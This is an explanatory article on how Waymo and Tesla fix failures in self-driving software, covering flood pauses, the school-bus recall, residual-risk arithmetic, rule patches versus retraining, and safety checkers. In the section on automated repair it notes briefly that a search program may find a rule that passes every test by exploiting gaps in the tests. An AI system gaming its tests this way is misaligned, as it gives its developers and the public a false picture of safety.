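After Atlanta, Waymo relied more on full pauses. It stopped service there, and in Dallas and Houston because of the forecast, bringing the total to four cities including San Antonio. Austin and then Nashville followed, but service had already resumed in some cities by the time AccuWeather counted six. Waymo said it would check the weather and road conditions before resuming service, and that it was working on further software updates for floods, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

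#### San Francisco: stopping in the wrong place

On 18 November 2026, a storm dropped 58.7 millimetres of rain on central San Francisco, almost as much as the city gets in an average November. Waymo had tracked the approaching storm for hours and had already reduced its fleet, according to a spokesperson's statement reported in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The company paused service across the Bay Area shortly after 11 a.m.

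That was too late for at least five Waymos, which were stuck in flooded streets, according to the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie. One passenger sat at a flooded junction for half an hour before Waymo's staff remotely moved her car to the right-hand lane. Service resumed the next day.

The failure in San Francisco was different from the one in San Antonio. Many of the cars seem to have stopped at the water and blocked junctions, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described. It is unclear whether Waymo had changed the software since May or whether the cars had always behaved this way on slower streets. Stopping is better than driving into a creek, but a car that stops in a junction during a flood gets in the way of other traffic, including fire engines.

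Waymo acted earlier for the next storm, announcing on Sunday 22 November that service would stop at 4 a.m. on Monday. It cited the forecast, unusually high tides and official safety warnings, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Lurie said the city had been talking to Waymo about the storms for several days.

By then the interim remedy was seven months old. Waymo does not seem to have filed the amended report that NHTSA demanded, though recent filings can be hard to find online at first. According to NHTSA, Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones also began with a restriction while Waymo was still developing the software remedy.

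### How much risk a guardrail leaves

A simple formula gives the number of failures to expect with a guardrail in place:

**residual risk = exposure × (1 − coverage) × failure probability**

Exposure is how often the cars would encounter the hazard without the guardrail. Coverage is the share of those encounters that the guardrail prevents. Failure probability is the chance that the software mishandles an encounter that still happens.

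If a hypothetical fleet would encounter ten flooded roads a month and its software mishandles 30% of them, the developer should expect 10 × 0.3 = 3 failures a month. A guardrail that prevents 80% of the encounters reduces that to 10 × (1 − 0.8) × 0.3 = 0.6.

A software fix lowers a different term, the failure probability. If engineers cut it from 30% to 6% and remove the guardrail, the result is again 0.6 failures a month. If they keep the guardrail as well, the result is 10 × 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.12 failures a month, which is a good reason to leave a guardrail in place for a while after a fix has gone out.

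Each of the three numbers can be worse than the developer thinks. Exposure rises in wetter seasons and as the fleet grows. In a very wet month with 40 encounters, the same guardrail leaves 2.4 failures, nearly as many as the fleet had in a normal month without it. Coverage drops when a storm develops faster than forecast, as it did in Atlanta. At 50% coverage, failures rise to 1.5 a month.

A guardrail can raise the probability of failure in the encounters that still get through, because they aren't a random sample. They tend to be sudden floods in unexpected places, which may also be the floods the software handles worst. If the software mishandles half of them, one failure a month will remain despite the guardrail.

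It is also hard to tell from experience how well a guardrail works. If failures are independent and the guardrail reduces the expected number per month from three to 0.6, the chance of a month without any rises from e^-3, or 5%, to e^-0.6, or about 55%. A month without failures is therefore decent evidence that the guardrail does something, but the developer should still expect a failure about every seven weeks.

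### Lost service and stranded cars

Each further step towards zero failures means giving up more rides. In spring 2026, Waymo provided more than half a million trips a week in ten major cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. That averages about 7,000 trips a day per city, though the actual figures surely vary a lot.

If the invented fleet serves a city of that average size and the guardrail cancels 2% of its trips, the fleet loses 4,200 trips over 30 days and avoids 2.4 failures, or 1,750 lost trips per failure avoided. Pausing the whole service for the month would avoid the remaining 0.6 failures but cancel about 206,000 more trips, or some 340,000 per additional failure avoided.

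A pause loses far fewer trips if the developer can time it. If nearly all the floods fall on four stormy days, pausing only on those days loses about another 27,000 trips and avoids almost as many failures as pausing for a month. Waymo did roughly this in San Francisco, but its pause in San Antonio was long and lost many trips.

Counting failures is a crude way to weigh them against lost trips, because failures vary in severity, from an empty car in a puddle to a car with a passenger in a river. Losing trips also creates a safety risk, because many of the riders will still go by road, with a human driver.

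A stranded car mostly causes problems for people who aren't Waymo's customers. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and some Waymos stopped in the middle of junctions while other drivers steered around them. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the company to take its cars off the streets, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Waymo paused service again a few days later because of a flash flood warning.

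A late pause can add to the trouble. Every car on the road when service stops has to reach a depot or a safe place to park, and in a flood it may have to drive through the water that prompted the pause. If Waymo pauses a day early, its cars are off the streets when the storm arrives, but riders lose a day of service even if the storm misses the city. The early pause in November fell in Thanksgiving week, when many riders had travel plans.

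## Quick fixes in hand-written code

Keeping cars away from a hazard doesn't make them better at handling it. Engineers have to change the software to improve that, and the quickest way is often to edit a heuristic. The edit may be a single line. Most of the work is finding that line and checking that the change does no harm elsewhere.

### From a logged failure to a hotfix

Engineers begin by replaying the recording of the failure with the software version that was on the car. If the simulated car makes the same mistake, they can use the replay to test changes. If it doesn't, the cause may be timing or hardware rather than a driving rule. Tesla's FSD Beta 10.3 had a fault of this kind.

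Next, developers look for the module at fault. In a modular stack, they can read what each module produced at every moment of the recording. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter from the regulator NHTSA, asks Waymo for a similar view of its school bus incidents, with video of each incident next to synchronized renderings of the car's planned paths and the predicted paths of other road users.

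Reading the outputs isn't always enough, because a small error in one module can cause a large one in a later module. Engineers can test a suspicion by overwriting one output with the correct value and running the scene again. Suppose a car pulls away from a stopped bus, and the log contains a prediction that the bus would drive off. Engineers replace that with a prediction that the bus will stay where it is. If the car now waits, the wrong prediction caused the mistake.

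Engineers could either improve the prediction or change the planning rule so that the car waits even when the prediction is wrong. If the prediction comes from a neural network, changing the rule is usually quicker.

A patch to a rule typically changes a threshold, a condition or a priority. For example, suppose a car moves out of the way when prediction gives at least a 50% chance that the driver of a nearby bus wants to pass. Engineers could raise the threshold to 80%, but this would also make the car less likely to move for city buses whose drivers do want to pass. They could add a condition, "unless it is a school bus with its lights flashing", which affects only school buses. Or they could rank waiting for a school bus above making way for anyone, but this would also change what the car does when an ambulance comes up behind it.

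A narrow change has fewer side effects but fixes less. For instance, the condition about flashing lights does not cover a bus whose lights have failed but whose stop arm is extended.

Engineers then rerun the failure with the patch in place, varying the speeds, distances and timing to check that the patch works beyond the exact scene they recorded. They also run the regression suite, a library of scenes that earlier versions handled correctly and the new version must too. For a school bus patch, some of the most informative scenes contain no school bus, such as the one with the ambulance. If the patched version passes these tests, the developer installs it on a few cars and then on the rest.

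Small logical errors turn up regularly in driving software. In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) examined 16,851 recorded code changes in two open-source systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, and identified 499 bugs. They sorted the bugs into 13 root causes, including missing condition checks and incorrect condition logic, which a programmer can correct in a few lines. Because the bugs come from the projects' development records and not from a fleet in daily service, we can't use them to estimate what share of failures on the road a small edit would fix.

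### Two sound rules and one wrong decision

Sometimes each rule is sensible on its own, but the rules cause a failure in combination. The following pseudocode is a simplified illustration, not Waymo's code.

```
# Bus rule: stay stopped for a school bus
if school_bus.stopped and (school_bus.lights_flashing
                           or school_bus.stop_arm_out):
    options.add("stay")

# Courtesy rule: do not block a priority vehicle
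if priority_vehicle.wants_to_move and my_car.is_in_its_way:
    options.add("go")

# Before the patch
if "go" in options:      drive_on()
elif "stay" in options:  remain_stopped()

# After the patch
if "stay" in options:    remain_stopped()
elif "go" in options:    drive_on()
```

The bus rule and the courtesy rule both work when a programmer tests the first with an ordinary school bus and the second with a fire engine. They conflict when a school bus counts as a priority vehicle and the car predicts that it is about to move. Both rules then apply, and the car's behaviour depends on which option the code checks first, so the patch swaps the order.

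The new order creates its own problems. If a fire engine comes up behind the waiting car, the car now stays where it is. Pulling over without passing the bus would be better, but neither rule includes that option, so someone has to write it. If a bus driver parks with the stop arm still out, a car that never passes a stop arm would wait indefinitely, so the software needs an exception, perhaps with a person to approve it.

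Waymo told NHTSA about a similar ranking error in the June 2026 freeway recall. Its cars had entered construction zones partly because the software prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards.

Conflicts get harder to rule out as engineers add rules. With n rules there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 rules make 1,225 pairs, and the 51st adds 50 more. Most pairs will never apply at the same moment, but engineers have to check to find out which ones can.

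#### Letting a program look for the patch

Researchers have tried to automate this kind of repair. In *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (2020), Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues worked on two industrial systems that combined four features, including cruise control and emergency braking. Such features can issue contradictory commands, such as speeding up and braking, and the car uses a set of rules to choose which command to follow.

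Their program changes the thresholds and the order of those rules, simulates each variant, and keeps those that reduce safety violations, starting with the most severe. It resolved the conflicts in both systems in less than 16 hours and did better than the existing repair methods they compared it with. This resembles the swap in the pseudocode, except that the program has to find which lines to swap.

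*FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses driving records to find the critical moments before a near miss or a traffic violation. A language model that can also read images then writes a new driving rule for Apollo in a small special-purpose language, so an engineer can read the rule before accepting it. In benchmark scenarios, the repaired software followed traffic laws better, avoided more collisions and reached its destination more often. A repair took about 15 minutes of analysis and cost $0.08 per violation.

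The eight cents covers only writing the rule, which is a small part of the cost of a patch for a real fleet. The developer still has to show that the rule is safe in all the other scenes. An automated search can make that harder, because it may find a rule that passes every available test by exploiting a gap in the tests. Someone also has to define what counts as a violation before either tool can remove it.

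### Patches that depend on a model's errors

A patch can start causing trouble long after engineers ship it, even if nobody changes it. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described this problem as "correction cascades" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). When a model almost does what a team needs, the quick solution is to leave it alone and add a small correction on top. But the correction depends on that model's particular errors, so replacing the model with a better one can make the whole system worse. If teams stack more corrections on the first, they may be unable to improve any part without breaking another.

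The corrections in the paper are themselves learned models, but hand-written patches can cause the same problem. In an invented example, a car turning left across oncoming traffic at night needs a gap of at least five seconds. An oncoming car is 100 metres away and approaching at 20 metres per second, so it will arrive in exactly five seconds. The table shows four successive changes to the software.

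| Stage | Speed from the network | Multiplier | Calculated arrival | Gap required by the code | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, which underestimates speeds at night by 20% | 16 m/s | None | 6.25 s | 5 s | Turns, but would also turn into a real gap of only 4 s |
| A programmer multiplies night speeds by 1.25 | 16 m/s | 1.25 | 5 s | 5 s | Turns, correctly |
| Engineers retrain the network, which removes its error | 20 m/s | 1.25 | 4 s | 5 s | Waits for no reason |
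| A second programmer shortens the required gap at night | 20 m/s | 1.25 | 4 s | 4 s | Turns, correctly |
| A third programmer deletes the obsolete multiplier | 20 m/s | None | 5 s | 4 s | Turns, but would also turn into a real gap of only 4 s |

Every edit here was reasonable for somebody who didn't know about the others, and the last one brought back the original danger.

Developers can reduce the risk by recording which model error each patch makes up for, and by running the tests with the patch on and off whenever they change the model. Sculley and colleagues suggest either training the model to make the correction itself, by adding an input that distinguishes the cases (here, whether it is dark), or accepting the extra work of building a separate model. The first option requires retraining, the slow step that the patch was supposed to avoid.

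### The school bus recall

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In its recall report to NHTSA, the company said that this feature had existed before the software release of 20 August 2025 without causing the school bus failure. That release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.

When the car was yielding to a school bus, the new method sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

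The courtesy rule had worked only as long as prediction rarely made a waiting car look like an obstacle. This dependence isn't quite a correction cascade, since Waymo gave no sign that anyone had written the rule to make up for prediction errors. The new method may even have been more accurate on average, and tests of prediction alone could have missed the problem.

Waymo did not disclose in the report whether the changed predictor was a neural network, or whether engineers wrote the fix by hand. The predictor was probably a neural network, since Waymo has published work on using them for prediction. The fix Waymo describes resembles the swap in the pseudocode, but Waymo could also have retrained a network to favor waiting.

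#### Eight weeks from the first event to the last car

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated why Waymo cars were passing school buses more often, found the cause and wrote a change. Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October to ship it as a hotfix. Waymo installed the hotfix and other improvements to behaviour around school buses on its cars between 5 and 17 November.

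Of those 56 days, 38 passed before the committee's decision, six between the decision and the first installation, and 12 during the rollout. Waymo would have gained more by noticing the pattern earlier than by speeding up the later steps.

The recall covered 3,067 systems. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. Waymo seems to have patched the software without first restricting service or returning to the previous release, although the failure was a regression. Its chronology mentions neither step during that period.

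NHTSA had opened an inquiry on 17 October because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta. A driverless Waymo came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus, crossed in front of the bus near children getting off, and turned left along its other side, past the stop arm. At the time, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, given that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

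Waymo said its engineers were analysing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which also implies that some had done so before the August release. A patch for the regression would return the rate to its old level, but not to zero.

#### Austin keeps counting

Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally, so the school district could count Waymo's violations without relying on the company. By 20 November the district had found 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, according to its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a Waymo drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

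Five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, which suggests the reassurance came too early. They are only weak evidence against the patch itself, because Waymo began installing it that day and some cars didn't have it until the 17th.

The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had made deeper changes and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This amounted to an interim guardrail covering just over eight hours a day. Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall.

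A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused to stop (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it said it believed the recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report contains no figures for either humans or Waymo's cars.

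By 1 December, two weeks after the last car got the hotfix, the district had counted a 20th violation. Early that month, Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot for a four-hour test with seven school buses from different manufacturers. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's buses, said there were "another two or three violations" after that, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Education Week (2026) reported a total of 23 by late January. Schools in Atlanta, which had recorded six violations, also asked Waymo not to offer rides during student arrival and dismissal.

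The patch seems to have helped in Austin but did not solve the problem. The district recorded four more violations between 20 November and 23 January, a period of about six school weeks, allowing for holidays. At the earlier rate, it would have recorded nine. If the rate had not changed, the chance of four or fewer would be 5 or 6%. This is a rough calculation from very few events, and it assumes that Waymo cars and buses met about as often as before.

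Austin's 19 violations are also hard to reconcile with Waymo's 12 citations. Waymo counted only citations that it linked to this fault, wherever they occurred, so its list omits at least seven of the Austin cases. Some may not have led to citations. Waymo may also have found that some had a different cause, in which case the hotfix would not have prevented similar violations.

#### A wrong answer from remote assistance

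One violation after the fix certainly involved something else. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, began investigating the Austin incidents on 23 January 2026. In March it published a preliminary account of one of them, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

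At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, during the hours when the district had wanted Waymo off the roads, an empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction on a wide undivided street. The bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

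Swapping the priority of two rules can't prevent this. The car had stopped and was waiting, as Waymo intended, but the wrong answer apparently removed its reason to wait, since a car can pass a bus without active signals. Waymo would have to change something other than the courtesy rule, such as how it trains its agents, what images they see, when a car may act on their answer, or how well the car itself recognises the signals, so that it doesn't have to ask.

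Waymo also seems to have been working on recognition. It told FOX 7 Austin that it had collected data with Austin ISD on "various light patterns and conditions" and that its performance had improved materially since the software updates (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop, including one that had been behind the Waymo. This somewhat supports Peña's point that human drivers are a low standard here, though a single stop is weak evidence of how either group drives in general.

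#### The recall query of November 2026

On Friday 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query checks whether a recall remedy was adequate. NHTSA made the query public the following Monday, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and closed its October 2025 inquiry in favour of the new one.

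NHTSA stated that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the hotfix. The most detailed account of the agency's document is a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). It reports that NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential and that the document lists eight citations from the Austin district. The post does not explain why this is fewer than the 19 violations the district had documented.

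"A majority" is a count of incidents, not a rate, so the hotfix may have made them less frequent even though most happened after it. The faulty release was on most of the fleet for about nine weeks before the hotfix was complete. If NHTSA's count runs up to the opening of the query, the period after the fix contains roughly 35 school weeks. Even if the hotfix had cut weekly incidents by 70%, more would have happened after it than during those nine weeks. Any growth in the number of trips near schools would further increase the share that happened after the fix.

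To judge the remedy properly, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus and behaved correctly. In a December 2025 letter, it asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each car. News reports on the query don't include those numbers.

The majority does show that the hotfix did not end the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. Part of that period was the summer holiday, and a car can pass a bus without being cited. If the violations did stop in March, a later change was probably responsible, because the November hotfix had been on every car throughout the winter.

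NHTSA also wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. If it finds that the same conflict between waiting and making way remained after the hotfix, Waymo's patch was faulty. If it finds mostly unrecognised signals and wrong answers from remote staff, the patch may have worked as designed but been too narrow. In either case, NHTSA could press Waymo for a new or wider recall.

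## Rule or network: which part of the software to change

Once engineers have found the cause of a failure, they must decide whether to write a rule or retrain a network. The choice depends mostly on whether the car perceived the scene correctly, whether anyone can state the right behaviour as a rule, and how many forms the situation takes. It also depends on whether that part of the software has any hand-written code.

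### A fault in perception or in the response

In a modular stack, a driving rule works on the list of objects that perception produces. A rule to stop for a chain across a driveway does nothing if the chain isn't on the list. Waymo's collisions with chains and gates seem to have happened because perception missed the objects. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* attributes at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024 to software that sometimes failed to detect thin or semi-stationary objects.

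In the San Antonio flood, the car detected the water and drove in anyway. A rule could help there because the planner already had the necessary information. But Waymo's report to NHTSA concerns lanes where the water is only "potentially" too deep to cross. A rule that stops the car at every such lane would also stop it at many harmless puddles. To stop only at dangerous water, the car needs a good estimate of depth, which is again a perception problem.

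A single recall can involve both kinds of fault. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars entered freeway construction zones because they prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. If engineers fixed only the prioritisation, a car would still drive into a zone it had not recognised.

Engineers can sometimes make up for weak perception by editing the code by hand. A detector usually gives each possible object a score, and the software ignores objects that score below a threshold. Lowering the threshold is a small edit, but it also lets through more false detections. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 passes through driveways, and there is a chain across the driveway on ten of them. If a lower threshold raises the share of chains detected from 40% to 80%, and the share of clear passes with a needless stop from 0.1% to 1%, the fleet detects four more chains and makes about 90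 more needless stops. Retraining can improve both rates because it can teach the detector to tell chains from shadows.

### When a short rule is enough

A rule such as "come to a complete stop at a stop sign" is easy to write down, and two engineers who watch the same recording will nearly always agree on whether the car obeyed it. They may well disagree about whether a car should have gone round a puddle. When people can't agree on a rule, examples of good driving specify the behaviour better.

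A rule also needs no training examples. If a city introduces an unusual sign at three junctions, a programmer can write a rule for it that afternoon, while a network may need many recordings of the sign before it responds reliably. Rules therefore suit rare situations with a clear right answer, as long as the perception system recognises them.

People direct traffic in many different ways, which is an argument against using rules, though a weaker one than it first appears. Police officers, firefighters and road workers all do it, using bare hands, torches or signs. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, adds that the person waving a car through a red light may not be a police officer, or the police may direct a robotaxi towards a highway where it isn't allowed. He expects developers to solve such cases one at a time, as they come up.

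That is probably too pessimistic. A programmer doesn't need 60 rules to cover five kinds of people giving four instructions with three kinds of equipment. A trained network can sort the combinations into a few categories, such as "an authorised person is telling this car to stop", and one rule can govern what the car does next. Hogan's case of the impostor remains hard, because the network would have to judge whether the person has authority.

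Finally, developers can patch a behavior by editing a rule only if hand-written code controls that behavior, and this can vary within one car. Tesla moved city driving to an end-to-end network earlier in 2024 but kept hand-written heuristics for highway driving until the end of September, according to Fortune (2025). Between those two changes, engineers could have edited a rule to correct how a car changed lanes on a highway, but they had no such rule for a similar mistake in the city.

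The table applies these criteria to four of Waymo's failures. The last column gives the fix that the criteria favour, which may differ from what Waymo did.

| Failure | Where the fault lay | Can a short rule state the right behaviour? | Fix the criteria favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates | Perception | Yes, but it works only if the car detects the barrier | Retrain the detector |
| Flooded faster roads | Response | Only roughly, because depth is hard to judge | A cautious rule first, then better estimates of depth |
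| Freeway construction zones | Perception, response or both | Yes, once the car recognises the zone | Retrain recognition and change the priority |
| Stopped school buses, August 2025 release | Prediction, which set off the wrong response | Yes: wait until the signals are off | Change the priority |

### Tesla's rolling stops, before and after the network

Tesla has had to deal with the same behaviour, rolling through stop signs, in both kinds of software.

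In October 2020, Tesla added a "rolling stop" function to FSD Beta that let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph without halting. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. The function had to be on in the driver's settings, the junction had to be an all-way stop, and every road entering it needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph, have a good enough view, and detect no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

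The function worked as Tesla had designed it. Tesla knew of no crashes related to it, but entering a junction without stopping can increase the risk of a crash. The company met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022, decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 cars, and planned to start sending out the correction in early February.

Tesla only had to disable the function to remove the behaviour, because the car already had code for stopping completely. That code took over whenever one of the seven conditions failed. Tesla also promised in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* that later FSD Beta releases would not contain the function.

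An end-to-end network can roll through a stop sign without any such function, because human drivers do it in the training data. In August 2023, Musk livestreamed a drive around Palo Alto in a Tesla running an early version of v12. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports that the car slowed at one stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy, who was in the car, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs.

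In Kothari's paraphrase, Musk said Tesla had "artificially" trained the network to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. He doesn't seem to have explained how. Musk also said that no line of code made the car stop, so Tesla must have changed the training examples, their weight in training or the objective. The rolling stop during the demonstration suggests that the training had not fully worked, though this was a single junction and v12 was still months from release.

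According to Elluswamy, drivers stop completely in about one of every 200 recorded encounters with a stop sign. For full stops to make up half of the training examples, Tesla would have to count each one about 199 times or discard nearly all the other examples. Even then, the network could learn to stop for people rather than for signs, because some of the drivers who stop completely do so because someone is crossing. Tesla would therefore also need examples of full stops at empty junctions.

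A change to the network is also harder to confirm. Engineers can check that the coded function no longer activates, but with the network they have to measure how often the car still rolls through junctions. If it stops properly at 300 test junctions in a row, they can be 95% confident only that it rolls through fewer than 1% of similar ones.

#### The 300,000 lines

Musk said during the drive that v11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and that v12 had "basically none of that". The release notes that customers received, as quoted by Teslarati, claim only that v12 replaced over 300,000 lines in the software for city streets. This fits better with Fortune's report that highway driving kept its heuristics until September 2024. Musk's statement and the release notes both come from Tesla, so there is no independent count.

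Tesla could still adjust some of the car's behaviour without retraining. In Europe in 2026, for example, it could lower the cap on speeding by changing a setting. A developer can keep limits like this outside the network, but they can't correct a subtle judgement the network has learned.

### Rules around a learned planner

A developer can also use rules to constrain a network. The simplest way is to add a checker, a separate program that examines each path the network proposes before the car follows it. It might check whether the tyres have enough grip for the turn, whether the path would hit anything, and whether it crosses a red light. If the path fails, the checker can alter it, for instance by slowing the car, or reject it and choose another.

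Vitelli, Chang and colleagues at Woven Planet, a Toyota subsidiary, tested such a system in *SafetyNet* (2021). They trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving and added a layer of rules that checked its plans for collisions and physical feasibility. When a plan failed, the layer replaced it with a safer path. The rules reduced the planner's collisions by 95% in simulation, and the team also used the system to drive a real car in downtown San Francisco.

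A reduction of 95% still leaves one collision in 20. The result is old, and 300 hours is very little training by current standards. A better planner makes fewer obvious mistakes, so a checker may now prevent a smaller share of its collisions.

In January 2026, NVIDIA presented driver assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA that runs an end-to-end network in parallel with a complete conventional stack, not just a checker. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, described an evaluator that lets the network drive when confidence in a safe result is high and otherwise switches to the conventional stack.

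Running a conventional stack alongside the network gives engineers hand-written code to patch again. If the network handled railway crossings badly, they could in principle assign crossings to the conventional stack while they retrained the network. But they have to maintain two stacks, and the evaluator can choose the wrong one. Always following the more cautious stack leads to more needless braking. If each stack brakes needlessly once every 1,000 miles, and they rarely do so at the same moment, the car brakes needlessly almost twice as often as it would with either stack alone.

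Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, combines learned components with a set of formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules include a minimum following distance that lets a car stop in time if the car ahead brakes hard. For its driverless system, Mobileye also uses two separate perception systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar.

Waymo's onboard validation layer is another form of checker, but it evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In San Antonio, the car had detected the water, but either no check required it to stop, or a check required it to stop and failed to take effect.

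### When the checker shares the planner's mistake

A checker cannot correct an error in the information it receives. A simplified version of the RSS distance rule makes this clear:

**required gap = v × t + v² / (2b) − u² / (2c)**

Here v is the car's own speed, t its reaction time and b its braking rate, while u and c are the speed and hardest braking rate of the car ahead. The first two terms give the distance the car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car ahead covers while stopping. (The full rule also allows for the car speeding up during its reaction time.)

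Suppose a car is travelling at 16 metres per second (about 36 mph), reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The car ahead is travelling at 8 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The required gap is 8 + 32 − 4 = 36 metres. The actual gap is 30 metres, so the checker should reject any plan to keep going at the same speed.

If perception wrongly puts the speed of the car ahead at 16 metres per second, the last term rises from 4 to 16 and the required gap falls to 24 metres, so the checker now accepts the plan. If the car ahead then brakes as hard as it can, the car behind hits it at nearly 7 metres per second, even though the formula was right and the checker calculated it correctly. If perception misses the car ahead altogether, the checker has no gap to calculate.

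A second source of perception helps because the software then misses an obstacle only if both sources miss it. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss only one in a million. Errors are rarely fully independent, because heavy rain can affect cameras and lidar together, and networks trained on similar data may fail on the same obstacles. If the second source misses 10% of the obstacles that the first one misses, both miss one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many as if their errors were independent.

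People can be a shared source of error too. In the Austin school bus incident of January 2026, a remote agent wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. A checker that accepted this answer would have let the car go. The car might have kept waiting if the checker had relied on the car's own detection of the lights.

### Recall 26E087: an officer hidden by traffic

Waymo's November 2026 recall over police officers directing traffic is hard to classify as either a perception fault or a response fault. It appears to cover the company's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

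The recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026. According to the summary of Waymo's filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer signalled a Waymo to stop at a junction, and it did. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction.

Waymo had given a different impression in an earlier report to NHTSA, which requires developers to report certain crashes. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces that report, which is probably about the same crash, though the public copy leaves out the day. In Austin that May, a Waymo stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, then went ahead once the cross traffic had cleared. An officer had sent another car through, and the two cars collided as the Waymo slowed to yield. The Waymo was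 moving at 8 mph. Waymo reported no injuries, but both cars needed towing.

In the later account, an officer stopped the Waymo, and the car recognised the signal but no longer acted on it once the officer was out of sight. The earlier report includes neither detail. Anyone who read only that report might conclude that the car had not recognised the police hand signals at all, and might start by retraining it to do so.

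Engineers could treat this as a lack of a rule that an instruction to stop applies until an officer withdraws it. They could equally treat it as a lack of memory, because the car can follow that rule only if it remembers the instruction. A programmer could add both in a few lines, as in this illustration, which again is not Waymo's code.

```
if officer.signals_stop:    must_wait = True
if officer.signals_go:      must_wait = False
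if must_wait:               remain_stopped()
```

When traffic hides the officer, neither of the first two conditions is true, so `must_wait` keeps its earlier value and the car stays where it is.

The illustration leaves out harder problems. If the officer drives away without waving the car on, the car waits forever. A time limit would release it, but if the limit is 30 seconds and a queue of lorries hides the officer for 40 seconds, the original danger returns. The car could ask remote assistance instead, though the remote agent may not be able to see the officer either. The software also has to work out whether a signal is meant for this car or for the next lane, which is hard to write as a rule.

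A network can also learn to remember, if it receives enough of the recent past. One that receives only the last five seconds of input can't recall an instruction from ten seconds ago, however many training examples engineers give it. They would have to give it a longer history or a way to store the instruction, and then retrain it.

By these criteria, the coded memory is the better first fix, at least if Waymo's planner has a place for one. The car had recognised the officer, the right behaviour can be stated in one sentence, and the variety of possible gestures matters less once the car has understood one of them. Waymo would then use retraining for gestures the car misreads.

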